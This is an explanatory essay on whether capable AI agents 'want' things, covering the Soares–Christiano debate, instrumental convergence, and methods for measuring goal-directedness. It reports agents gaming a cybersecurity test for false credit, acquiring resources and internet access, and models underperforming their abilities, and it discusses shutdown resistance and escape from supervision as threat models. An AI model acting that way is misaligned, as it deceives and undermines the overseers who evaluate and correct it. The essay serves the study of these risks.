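Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments. Suppose a model is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" Its proposals take account of obstacles, and if someone connects it to the right tools it will often bring X about. But one can ask the same model about Y. Christiano's objection has these steps:

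1. A model with a suitable prompt can meet Soares's definition of wanting X.
2. With a different prompt, the same model pursues Y, so whoever writes the prompt controls what it wants.
3. The arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, or to test it.
4. So a system can want things in Soares's sense without being dangerous in the way those arguments describe.

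Christiano called it "a sleight of hand" to show that a system wants something in the first sense and then draw conclusions that require the second. The office manager's agent illustrates the difference. It may try three websites and a telephone line to get Maya to Leeds, but it would presumably have worked just as hard to get her to Hull if the manager had typed "Hull".

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that whether a system wants things was a separate question from whether people can control it. He agreed that a system that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but "it would still count as wanting things". On this view, we should first establish that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and then ask whether people will be able to see and choose what future systems want. He also thought that models with suitable prompts and scaffolds already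 wanted things to some degree.

Kokotajlo seems right that a system can "want" a goal someone else gave it, just as an accountant can want to finish an audit that an employer assigned. But this answer also means that Christiano is right on the more important point, that ability at long tasks doesn't show a system is dangerous without a separate argument about control. Soares's second claim is meant to provide that argument.

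Christiano did not reject that claim outright. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that correlated with reward during training. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence and saw no special connection with long tasks. If he is right, every new model gives us some evidence about the danger, and models that show no such wants should reassure us a little. But if Soares is right, we learn very little from not seeing them in models that can't yet do long tasks.

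Another commenter pointed out that people can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. Someone replied that this changes the question from whether a system can plan for an outcome without wanting that outcome to whether it can plan for the outcome without wanting anything. The person making the plan still wants something, such as to answer a question or win an argument. This is a good defence of Soares's first claim, but again makes the claim less informative, since wanting to answer a question is usually harmless.

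### Does a chess program want to win?

Soares counts a chess program as a modest case of wanting, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves. A commenter objected that the program does nothing to stop you if you turn the board over or swap the pieces mid-game. If the program still counts as wanting to win, we learn nothing about how an AI system will behave in the world from knowing that it wants something. Otherwise, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting the outcome.

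One commenter replied that the program wants to win only within the space it operates in. It takes in positions and outputs moves, and nothing in its training could have taught it about tables or people. A model that had learned from all kinds of human writing, and could output any text, would have many more options. If developers then trained it very hard never to lose at chess, it might find ways to avoid losing that had nothing to do with playing well. Another commenter said that the easiest way never to lose is never to play. A program that learned to play video games did something similar when it paused Tetris to avoid losing.

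So we can accept that the chess program wants to win, as long as we say which obstacles it can deal with. It can overcome nearly any defence, but it can't do anything about an overturned board. The objection works only against someone who infers from the program's skill at chess that it could also deal with an overturned board. It applies to Soares's argument to the extent that the argument treats skill at removing obstacles as a general ability, so that a system that can debug a large program can also get round the people supervising it. That may well be true of a system with broad knowledge of the world, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

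### Asking for one good action at a time

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested that a system could achieve distant outcomes without wanting them. Someone could ask a model which action would be best now, carry it out, and then ask again. This method can handle the unforeseeable obstacles Soares raised, because each new question can include whatever has just gone wrong.

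In a sense, language-model agents already work like this, since the scaffold asks the model for one message or tool call at a time. The important difference is whether developers train the model by rewarding the final outcome or by having people judge each action when it happens. In Greenblatt's example, a project lasts six months and a person rates each hour of the system's work by how useful it looks for the long-term objective. A system trained this way seems more likely to want the rater's approval for the current hour than to want the outcome in six months. It might still deceive the rater, but it would have less reason to make plans that take months to succeed.

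Greenblatt compared this to a company, which can pursue a ten-year strategy through employees who mostly want to satisfy their managers this month. Another commenter replied that this is still wanting, passed down a chain of incentives. Greenblatt agreed, but said that the wants needn't be long-term, and that their time horizon matters a great deal to how dangerous a system is.

People may misjudge which actions are useful, so a system that aims at their judgement may do worse than one trained on results. Greenblatt thought it unclear how much worse it would do. Even if the model does not steer towards the outcome, the combined system of model, scaffold and raters may, which raises the question of which parts to count as the thing that wants it.

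### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Soares's warning that a system might resist shutdown relies on an older idea called instrumental convergence: many different final goals share the same useful means. The warning therefore doesn't depend on what the system wants. Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Maya's agent needs money for a ticket to Leeds, and it would also need money for a ticket to Hull or for flowers. It can't buy any of these if someone switches it off first. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* gives the usual list of common means: self-preservation, preserving one's desires, improving oneself and acquiring resources. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine.

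Having more options is useful for most goals. Suppose an agent ranks four outcomes in a random order. Turning left leads to one of them, and turning right lets the agent choose among the other three. An agent that always heads for its favourite will turn right under 75% of the possible rankings, so we can predict its choice fairly well without knowing what it wants.

But 75% is the proportion of rankings that favour turning right. A real system has a 75% chance of turning right only if training is equally likely to produce any of the rankings and the system does what its ranking favours. Gallow similarly distinguishes the thesis that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the further thesis that superintelligent agents will pursue it. The first could be true and the second false if most systems have goals of a special kind or don't reliably take the best means to them.

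The full argument for danger uses several senses of "wants":

| Premise | Sense of wanting that it requires |
|---|---|
| Resources and continued operation help with most final goals | None, since this is about goals and the world |
| The system has a final goal | Behavioural, and lasting long enough for those means to pay off |
| It works out which means would help and takes them without being told to | Behavioural, across many situations, including some where people are the obstacle |
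| People cannot change the goal or discover it in time | A want that the prompt does not set and that tests do not reveal |

None of the premises requires the system to have feelings, or even to want anything in the functional sense, though someone who found a desire-like state inside it could check for a hidden goal without waiting for it to act. Success at a long task is evidence for the second premise and part of the third, but not for the last, so Christiano's objection matters here too. An agent whose only goal is to get Maya to Thursday's meeting would also have little use for a larger data centre.

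Gallow used decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to examine how a rational agent with random basic desires would tend to behave. He found a bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and keeping more choices open later. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

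### Do the systems have the right kind of goal?

*Against Instrumental Convergence* accepts that systems built to maximise most simple utility functions, which score outcomes by how far they satisfy a goal, would try to survive and gather resources. But it argues that most possible minds are not maximisers of this kind. The usual reply appeals to coherence arguments. Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Whatever you care about, you do best by giving those things consistent numerical values and maximising the expected total, so advanced systems should come to behave like maximisers.

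Coherence alone does not show that a system will seek resources, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a function can assign one to the exact sequence of actions the system performed and zero to every other sequence. A system that stays still forever is a perfect maximiser of such a function, yet it has no use for resources. An argument that coherent systems seek resources must therefore also assume that the system cares about lasting features of the world, and that assumption must be justified by something other than coherence.

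*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not protect its goals, because being rational about means is taking suitable means to the goals one has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so hasn't failed to take the means to any of its goals. A reply on LessWrong calls this a dispute about the word "goal". Gandhi cares about avoiding murder in such a way that he would not choose to become someone who murders, and the writer fears AI systems that care about something in that way.

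The reply seems correct for agents like Gandhi, who decides whether to change while he still cares about the victims. But it isn't obvious that AI systems will have goals like his. A commenter on Soares's post observed that many human wants form and dissolve without anyone trying to preserve them, much as an apple-pie business opens while pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Someone with such a want could still work to overcome obstacles while it lasted. A system with goals like these would meet the behavioural definition of wanting and still might let people replace its goals, so the fact that a system pursues its goals persistently doesn't show that it will protect them from change.

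Arepo (2026), who is not a specialist, makes a broader attack in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo says that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so vaguely that the idea may never have yielded a real prediction. On the most charitable reading, Arepo thinks, it predicts the behaviour of AI systems much worse than a good general model should. It also resembles other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, few of which came true. Arepo wants a framework based on observation instead, and worries that the present one may be justifying warlike and nationalistic policies.

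Defenders can answer that the thesis is about strategies and was never meant to describe any particular machine. The reference article *Instrumental convergence* presents it as the observation that very different goals can lead to very similar strategies. On that reading, it is like the fact that most chess players want to keep their queen, and a model that behaves otherwise does not refute it. But then, as Arepo complains, the thesis can't be used to predict anything about a system until someone shows that the system has suitable goals and pursues them well.

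### What longer tasks have shown since 2023

AI systems no longer mostly fail at long tasks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the change to 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex began to automate software tasks that take hours. These agents keep trying when their code fails, which fits Soares's expectation that AI systems would steer more persistently as they got better at long tasks.

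But they also fit Christiano's. A coding agent usually gets its target from its user, and the same model will repair a database for one person and build a game for another. In 2023 Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI systems couldn't do until they wanted things, and suspected that Soares would still be making the same argument when AI had made research ten times faster. Another commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems could write novels that readers liked at least as much as a random one from an American bookshop. If so, the commenter thought it 85% likely that a system could do this while remaining as much of a tool as GPT-4. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how tool-like a system is, and someone replied that this was almost the whole disagreement, so even a very good novel would not have settled it.

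The incidents of summer 2026 are better evidence, because the agents did things that nobody had asked for. In July a group of OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get credit for false solutions on a cybersecurity test, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks that this and similar cases show beyond reasonable doubt that AI can have wants of the kind people were worried about. By "wants", as Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes him, Gowers means "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Cheung summarises his account of the risk of extinction as a product of three probabilities:

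*P*(doom) = *P*(*A* | *K*, *W*) × *P*(*K* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

*W* means that AI has wants of any kind, *K* that it wants us dead, and *A* that it has the power to kill us. This breakdown is another form of Kokotajlo's separation of questions. Gowers puts *P*(*W*) at almost 100%. Anyone who accepts such a weak definition of wanting should agree about *P*(*W*), but can still think that either of the other probabilities is tiny.

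The July incident partly supports Soares's second claim. The agents kept pursuing a target despite obstacles, and the target was not quite the intended one, since OpenAI was presumably testing whether they could solve the problems. The incident fits Christiano's account at least as well, because a score is very close to the kind of reward he expected systems to want. Cheung adds that the test's creators believed 30–40% of its tasks had been made impossible by mistake, and that the agents had learned in training to be very persistent. Greenblatt had said in 2023 that people could control what language-model agents want because human engineers wrote the prompts and scaffolds, but that this would no longer be true if most of the agents' power came from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. Kokotajlo accepted that condition.

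It is less clear whether the incidents confirm instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe agents that not only cheated but also acquired resources and internet access, which looks like gathering the means to achieve a goal. But Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that models can also acquire a tendency to seek power from the character they adopt or directly from reinforcement learning, without working out that power would help them. They might then carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no chance of succeeding. If Taylor is right, an agent that acquires resources isn't necessarily doing so to serve a further goal.

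A mismatch between what developers intended and what a system wants does not have to lead to disaster. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues against Soares and Yudkowsky that AI systems with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. An agent might have a strange mix of wants, as Soares expects, and still stop when told to. Soares's argument for danger requires those wants to also affect what the agent does when told to stop, and success at long tasks doesn't show that they will.

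## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour alone?

Soares and Christiano had no agreed way to measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised towards a given goal. A reliable measure would let researchers compare two models, or check whether training had made one of them more goal-directed. Researchers usually start from behaviour because a log of an agent's actions is easier to get and read than a record of a network's internal activity.

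### Every behaviour fits some goal

Suppose a researcher takes the log of the agent that booked Maya's train and looks for a utility function that its actions maximise. Such a function always exists, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. Finding one is therefore informative only if the function must also be simple, predict actions better than some rival description, or keep working in new situations.

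Simplicity helps less than one might expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which says what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all its skill and all its biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses a suitable planner. The agent that buys Maya's ticket might be any of these:

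- an agent that wants the ticket and plans well
- an agent that wants to avoid getting the ticket and always does the opposite of what would serve it
- an agent that wants nothing, whose planner produces these actions whatever the reward
- an agent that wants to perform exactly these actions, one after another

Only the first reading is sensible. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, the reading with everything reversed is about as simple as the sensible one, and the other two are simpler. Their argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language. They also point out that watching the agent in more environments may not remove the ambiguity. They were writing about machines that infer what humans want, but the same problem arises when people try to infer an AI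 system's goals. The observer has to assume something about how rational the agent is. Every measure below relies on such an assumption, usually that the agent mostly does what serves its goal and makes random mistakes.

### Agents, devices and rocks

One way to use such an assumption is to make goals compete with other explanations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. As an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best available action towards it. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

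*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / [*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many particular goals or rules. In the most general version, each extra bit of description halves a goal or rule's weight in the average, so simpler ones count for more. By this measure, a falling stone is a device. We could say that it wants to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is on the borderline, since "heat when it's too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 degrees". For the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the device description is a very long list of network weights, while "it wants to win" takes four words.

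In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to this approach for two reasons. First, if a system makes only one two-way choice, its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress. Second, the approach considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to block a pipe might pass for an agent that wants to stop the water. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would behave the same way in a pipe too wide for it to block.

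Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse standing between two squares on slippery ice, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. To test the mouse, an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, gives the mouse a chance to learn this, and sees whether it changes direction. A thermostat fails this kind of test, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, since they would have built it differently for a cooler. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends.

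Tests of whether a system adapts to change are hard to apply to a language-model agent. Its weights are usually frozen, but it may change its plan if someone tells it that the booking site has stopped taking cards. It can then pass such a test for any change it can pick up from its context.

### How much does the goal help to predict?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) objected that the test in *Discovering Agents* gives only a yes or a no, and that the answer can depend on how the researcher labels the variables. They proposed a numerical measure instead, based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

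Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a goal that the researcher proposes, such as getting some cheese. For each level of success that a mouse could have, the researcher constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve it. The result is a family of imaginary mice that differ in how reliably they get the cheese and have no other habits. The researcher finds the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, and compares its predictions with those of a coin toss:

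MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π′(*D* | *x<sub>D</sub>*) − log(1/*n<sub>D</sub>*) ) ]

Here *U* is the utility function, π is the real policy and π′ ranges over the imaginary ones. The sum runs over the decisions *D*. At each decision, *x<sub>D</sub>* is the available information and *n<sub>D</sub>* is the number of options. E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the real system does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

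Suppose the cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is before moving left or right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The imaginary mice choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how rational they are. If the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, β = log 2 predicts its behaviour best, because it gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going to the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 if each direction is predicted with probability ½.

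| Chance that the mouse goes to the cheese | Best prediction from the goal | Coin toss | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues give the same 0.19 and 0.69 for their own example and prove that random behaviour always scores zero. Doubling all the utilities halves β and leaves the score unchanged.

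The score can be read as a measure of evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that record is about seven times as probable if the mouse chooses the cheese 80% of the time as it is if the mouse chooses at random (e^(10 × 0.19) ≈ 7). A longer series of decisions can therefore reach a higher total. Success at an easy goal gives less evidence than success at a hard one. In a simulated grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, the best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. With the goal widened to three squares, the best policy scored only 16.8, because more policies would have done well by accident.

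To deal with the twitching creature, MacDermott and colleagues let the researcher choose which variables the goal can be about, but exclude the system's own actions. If goals could be about actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore not be very insightful. For Maya's agent, one should ask whether the aim of having a valid ticket in the booking system predicts its choices well, since the answer for an aim of writing "I need the card details" is trivial.

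Under this measure, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. This is the reversed agent from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and giving a negative score to any behaviour that does worse than chance deals with it. A more lasting limitation is that the scores can't show that an agent pursues one goal for the sake of another. If the agent's choices affect Maya's arrival only through her ticket, its score for the ticket must be at least as high as its score for her arrival, even if it pursues the ticket only for the sake of the arrival. Showing that it does so needs a different kind of test.

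To calculate the score, the researcher needs a log and must also be able to run other policies in the same environment to find out what they would have achieved. The score covers only the situations the system met, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first step takes them into different parts of the grid.

### Trying as hard as one can

A mouse that badly wants cheese but has no sense of smell will go the wrong way half the time and score zero. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, think that measures of this kind mix up motivation with ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they compare what the model achieved with what it could have achieved:

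GD = (E[*R*<sub>actual</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>random</sub>]) / (E[*R*<sub>best</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>random</sub>])

*R* is the result on a task, and E denotes its average. *R*<sub>random</sub> is the result of choosing actions at random, and *R*<sub>best</sub> is the best result any policy with the model's level of capability could achieve.

A model might be asked to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two chosen at random make 15 centimetres on average. If the model measures well enough to reach 17 centimetres but only reaches 16.5, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over the random average, and its goal-directedness is 0.75. Another model measures less accurately and could reach 16 centimetres at most. If it does reach 16, its goal-directedness is 1, although its tower is lower.

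The difficult part is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones and test those separately. For the tower they proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block. Each measurement is noisy, with a typical error of 10%, and the model can take as many as it likes. Record how far off its final estimates are.
2. Take the true heights of the blocks in the tower task and add errors drawn from that record.
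3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and add up their true heights.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average is the result that the model would get if it measured as carefully in the tower task as it did when measuring was its only job.

The researchers used four main tasks. Besides the tall tower, they asked models to divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible, which requires reasoning but no measuring. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, and the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task added unknown block heights to all of this. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task and subtask 30 times with fresh random values at three, four and five blocks.

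Most of the models performed below their own capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall only slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. In the most common failure, which was easy to see in the logs, every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but were no better than the other models when they had to work out the arrangement first.

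Everitt and colleagues also tried changing the model's motivation directly, by telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks, but even the encouraged model did far worse than its measuring ability allowed.

These results show that a model can perform worse than its abilities allow, and the researchers checked that longer contexts alone didn't explain the shortfall. It is less clear that a lack of motivation towards the goal explains it. As the researchers point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, and this could be why a model stops measuring early. Such a model would have low goal-directedness towards the tower and perhaps high goal-directedness towards brevity. The method also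 assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model held back equally on both, its estimated capability would fall along with its performance, and it would seem to be doing its best.

The researchers queried these models in March and April 2025, so the scores are for agents that newer ones have since replaced. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because those models kept inventing the environment's responses.

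### Not trying, or mistaken about the maze?

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate grids to reach a goal square. The model could see the whole grid as text. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's moves depended on the task rather than on incidental features of the layout. But it was sometimes distracted by a useless key, which it picked up in 17% of the runs where there was no door to unlock.

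When the model moves the wrong way, it may be pursuing the goal badly, or pursuing it well with a wrong idea of where things are. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases, so Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity just before it reasoned about a move. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map.

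This is consistent with many of the mistakes coming from an inaccurate map. But with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also agreed slightly better overall with the real grid than with the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer at the positions the probes read, the model's choices didn't change, so they haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves. Still, the experiment shows that a behavioural score leaves out what the model represents internally. Wrong turns would lower the model's goal-directedness in MacDermott and colleagues' sense whether or not it internally represented the right square.

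### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use variations on the mouse example to challenge the whole idea of measuring goal-directedness from behaviour. In one, the grid has no cheese, so every route is equally good and a hungry mouse looks the same as one wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

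They also ask what "wanting the cheese" covers. The mouse may want this piece or any piece, it may want to eat the cheese now or just to claim it, or it may only want to stop being hungry. The general problem is to distinguish an agent directed towards one state of affairs from an agent directed towards the same state with one more detail. Finally, they put two mice in the grid, each watching the other. Each mouse's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing.

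The objections don't all affect the two measures in the same way:

| Objection | MEG | Capability-conditioned measure |
|---|---|---|
| No cheese | Every behaviour scores 0 | No score, because the formula divides zero by zero |
| Black hole | 0 if only reaching the hole counts, but possibly more if the side the mouse chose counts too | No score, for the same reason |
| Granularity | The score depends on which variables and goals the researcher includes | The instruction fixes the goal, but a high score may also fit nearby goals |
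| Two mice | The researcher must hold the other mouse's behaviour fixed | The best possible result depends on what the other mouse does |

Rajcic and Søgaard think the case without cheese shows that the behavioural definition is too permissive, since any agent would then be directed towards anything outside its influence. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that their formula gives zero there, and they prove that it always does for outcomes a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid. This is true, but it matters only if we read the score as a judgement of whether the mouse is goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues read it as the amount of evidence that the behaviour provides, which is none in an empty grid, and they say explicitly that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

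Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the capability-conditioned measure might in theory handle some of these cases, because it accounts for what the agent can do. But in the empty grid and beside the black hole, the best result equals the random one, so the formula yields no value. This is a reason not to use those grids as tests, but it isn't a serious flaw in the measure.

The more serious problem is granularity, which the simulated cliff illustrates. When MacDermott and colleagues had an algorithm search for the utility function that best explained the policies, the scores stayed between 32 and 36 however wide the researchers made the goal. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted them better than the goal they had been set. Similarly, an agent that always books Maya the first train that arrives on time can be described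 well as wanting her to be punctual, but better as wanting her on that train. To tell which description holds up, one would have to cancel the train and see what the agent does.

Researchers have also tried to identify goals by looking inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. But raw weights are hard to interpret, and the experiment doesn't rule out other methods. Arghal and colleagues recovered a good deal of information from a network's activity while it was working on a task.

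### What behaviour can't tell an observer

People mostly attribute goals to a system to predict what it will do in situations they haven't seen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this is possible under assumptions that favour the observer: the agent always chooses what it expects to be best, the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and the agent is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

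Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the population it was trained on, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. It must now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original population, 40% of patients already had that level, and A worked for half of them and B for all of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at that level. So if everyone has the new level, A could work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B for 40% to 100%.

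An AI will choose B if it expects A to work for 20% of patients and B for 80%, but it will choose A if it expects A to work for 80% and B for 40%. Both sets of expectations agree with everything that happened in training, so the observer can't tell which set the AI has, even after unlimited observation of the old patients.

Bellot and colleagues prove that when someone fixes a variable in this way, the observer can rule out a choice if and only if some alternative is better even in the least favourable case. In the medical example, the observer can't rule out any choice. The rarer the new circumstances were in the old data, the wider the ranges become and the less the observer can rule out. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, whatever the data.

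All this assumes that the observer knows the goal. Suppose instead that the AI pursues its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the official one. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they can't infer anything from past behaviour about what the AI will do for the new patients. They can infer something if they know that the AI's measure indicates health at least 90% of the time when the official one does. The advantage that the AI expects B to have over A then lies between −64 and +82 percentage points, compared with between −40 and +80 when the goal is known.

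This result bears on Soares's worry that a system may pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. A good training record is evidence about such a system only to the extent that one can say how its real target relates to the intended one, which the record doesn't show. The result is also a reason to test in many different environments, since Bellot and colleagues show that additional ones narrow the range. But the observer can't always arrange the situation that matters most, such as one in which an agent could really escape supervision.

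### Does the observer's choice make the measure useless?

Someone has to choose the goal, the variables, the baseline and the test situations before either formula gives a number. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues had already accepted that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation.

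The score does depend on these choices, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, yet two surveyors with the same ruler will agree about it. Given the same cheese, the same two directions and the same coin toss for comparison, anyone who does the calculation will find that a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. Dennett took a similar view of patterns in behaviour, holding that the behaviour determines how well a description fits, even though we choose the description.

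Because of this dependence, "This model has a goal-directedness of 0.75" means very little without the task, and a MEG score from one grid can't be compared directly with a score from a longer one. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could also choose variables unrelated to any goal the system was likely to have, so it would be better to fix the variables before running the test.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided users state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch how persistent behaviour develops, without trying to say what its goal is. But this also requires someone to choose what to simulate and what counts as persistence. They acknowledge the related difficulty that people may use agents quite differently in the future.

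A better test of a measure is whether scores on some tasks predict what a system does on others. Everitt and colleagues have modest evidence that scores on their measure do. Their models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when the researchers counted how many times a model measured a single block, and when they knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the model would start again. All of these tests used the same world of blocks, and several shared subtasks, so some agreement was to be expected. Everitt and colleagues say that ideally one would use hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

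## How can one tell that a step is taken for the sake of another goal?

One can't tell from goal-directedness scores whether the booking agent pursues Maya's ticket for the sake of the meeting. To find out, one has to make the ticket useless for the meeting and see whether the agent still tries to buy it. People regularly pass this kind of test. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out, they don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone.

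### The counterfactual test

A purely instrumental step should disappear when the outcome it serves is already guaranteed, or when the step has stopped contributing to that outcome. Suppose the agent is about to buy a ticket for the 7.40 when a message arrives from the manager. What it does next should depend on why it wanted the ticket:

| News in the message | If it wants the ticket only for the meeting | If it wants Maya to have a ticket for its own sake |
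|---|---|---|
| Maya already has a ticket | Stops trying to buy one | Stops trying to buy one |
| A colleague will drive Maya to Leeds | Stops trying to buy one | Buys the ticket |
| The meeting has moved online | Stops trying to buy one | Buys the ticket |

An agent that stops shopping once Maya has a ticket evidently wanted her to have one. But it would stop whichever reason it had for wanting that, so we can't learn the reason from the first message. The message does test whether the agent asked for card details in order to pay for the ticket, because if it did, it should now stop asking for them. Each step in a plan needs its own test, which changes whatever that step is supposed to serve.

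If the agent still buys the ticket after a message says the meeting has moved online, it may not have noticed or believed the message. If it stops, it might have done so because any message interrupts it, so an experimenter should also send one that changes nothing relevant, such as news about the lunch menu. A step can also serve two purposes. If Maya is visiting a client in Leeds that afternoon, the agent has good reason to buy the ticket even though the meeting is online.

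### Rats that go on pressing the lever

Psychologists began using a test of this kind on animals in the 1980s. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the test, called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to do something for food, such as pressing a lever. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, usually by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill. If the rat stops pressing, they call the pressing goal-directed. If it keeps pressing, they call the pressing a habit, a response that the surroundings trigger automatically.

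Letting the animal eat its fill of the reward also works. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers gave mice 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing a lever, and on another day with a different flavour. The mice consumed about the same amount each time, but those with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour than after the other one, so they were pressing for that flavour in particular.

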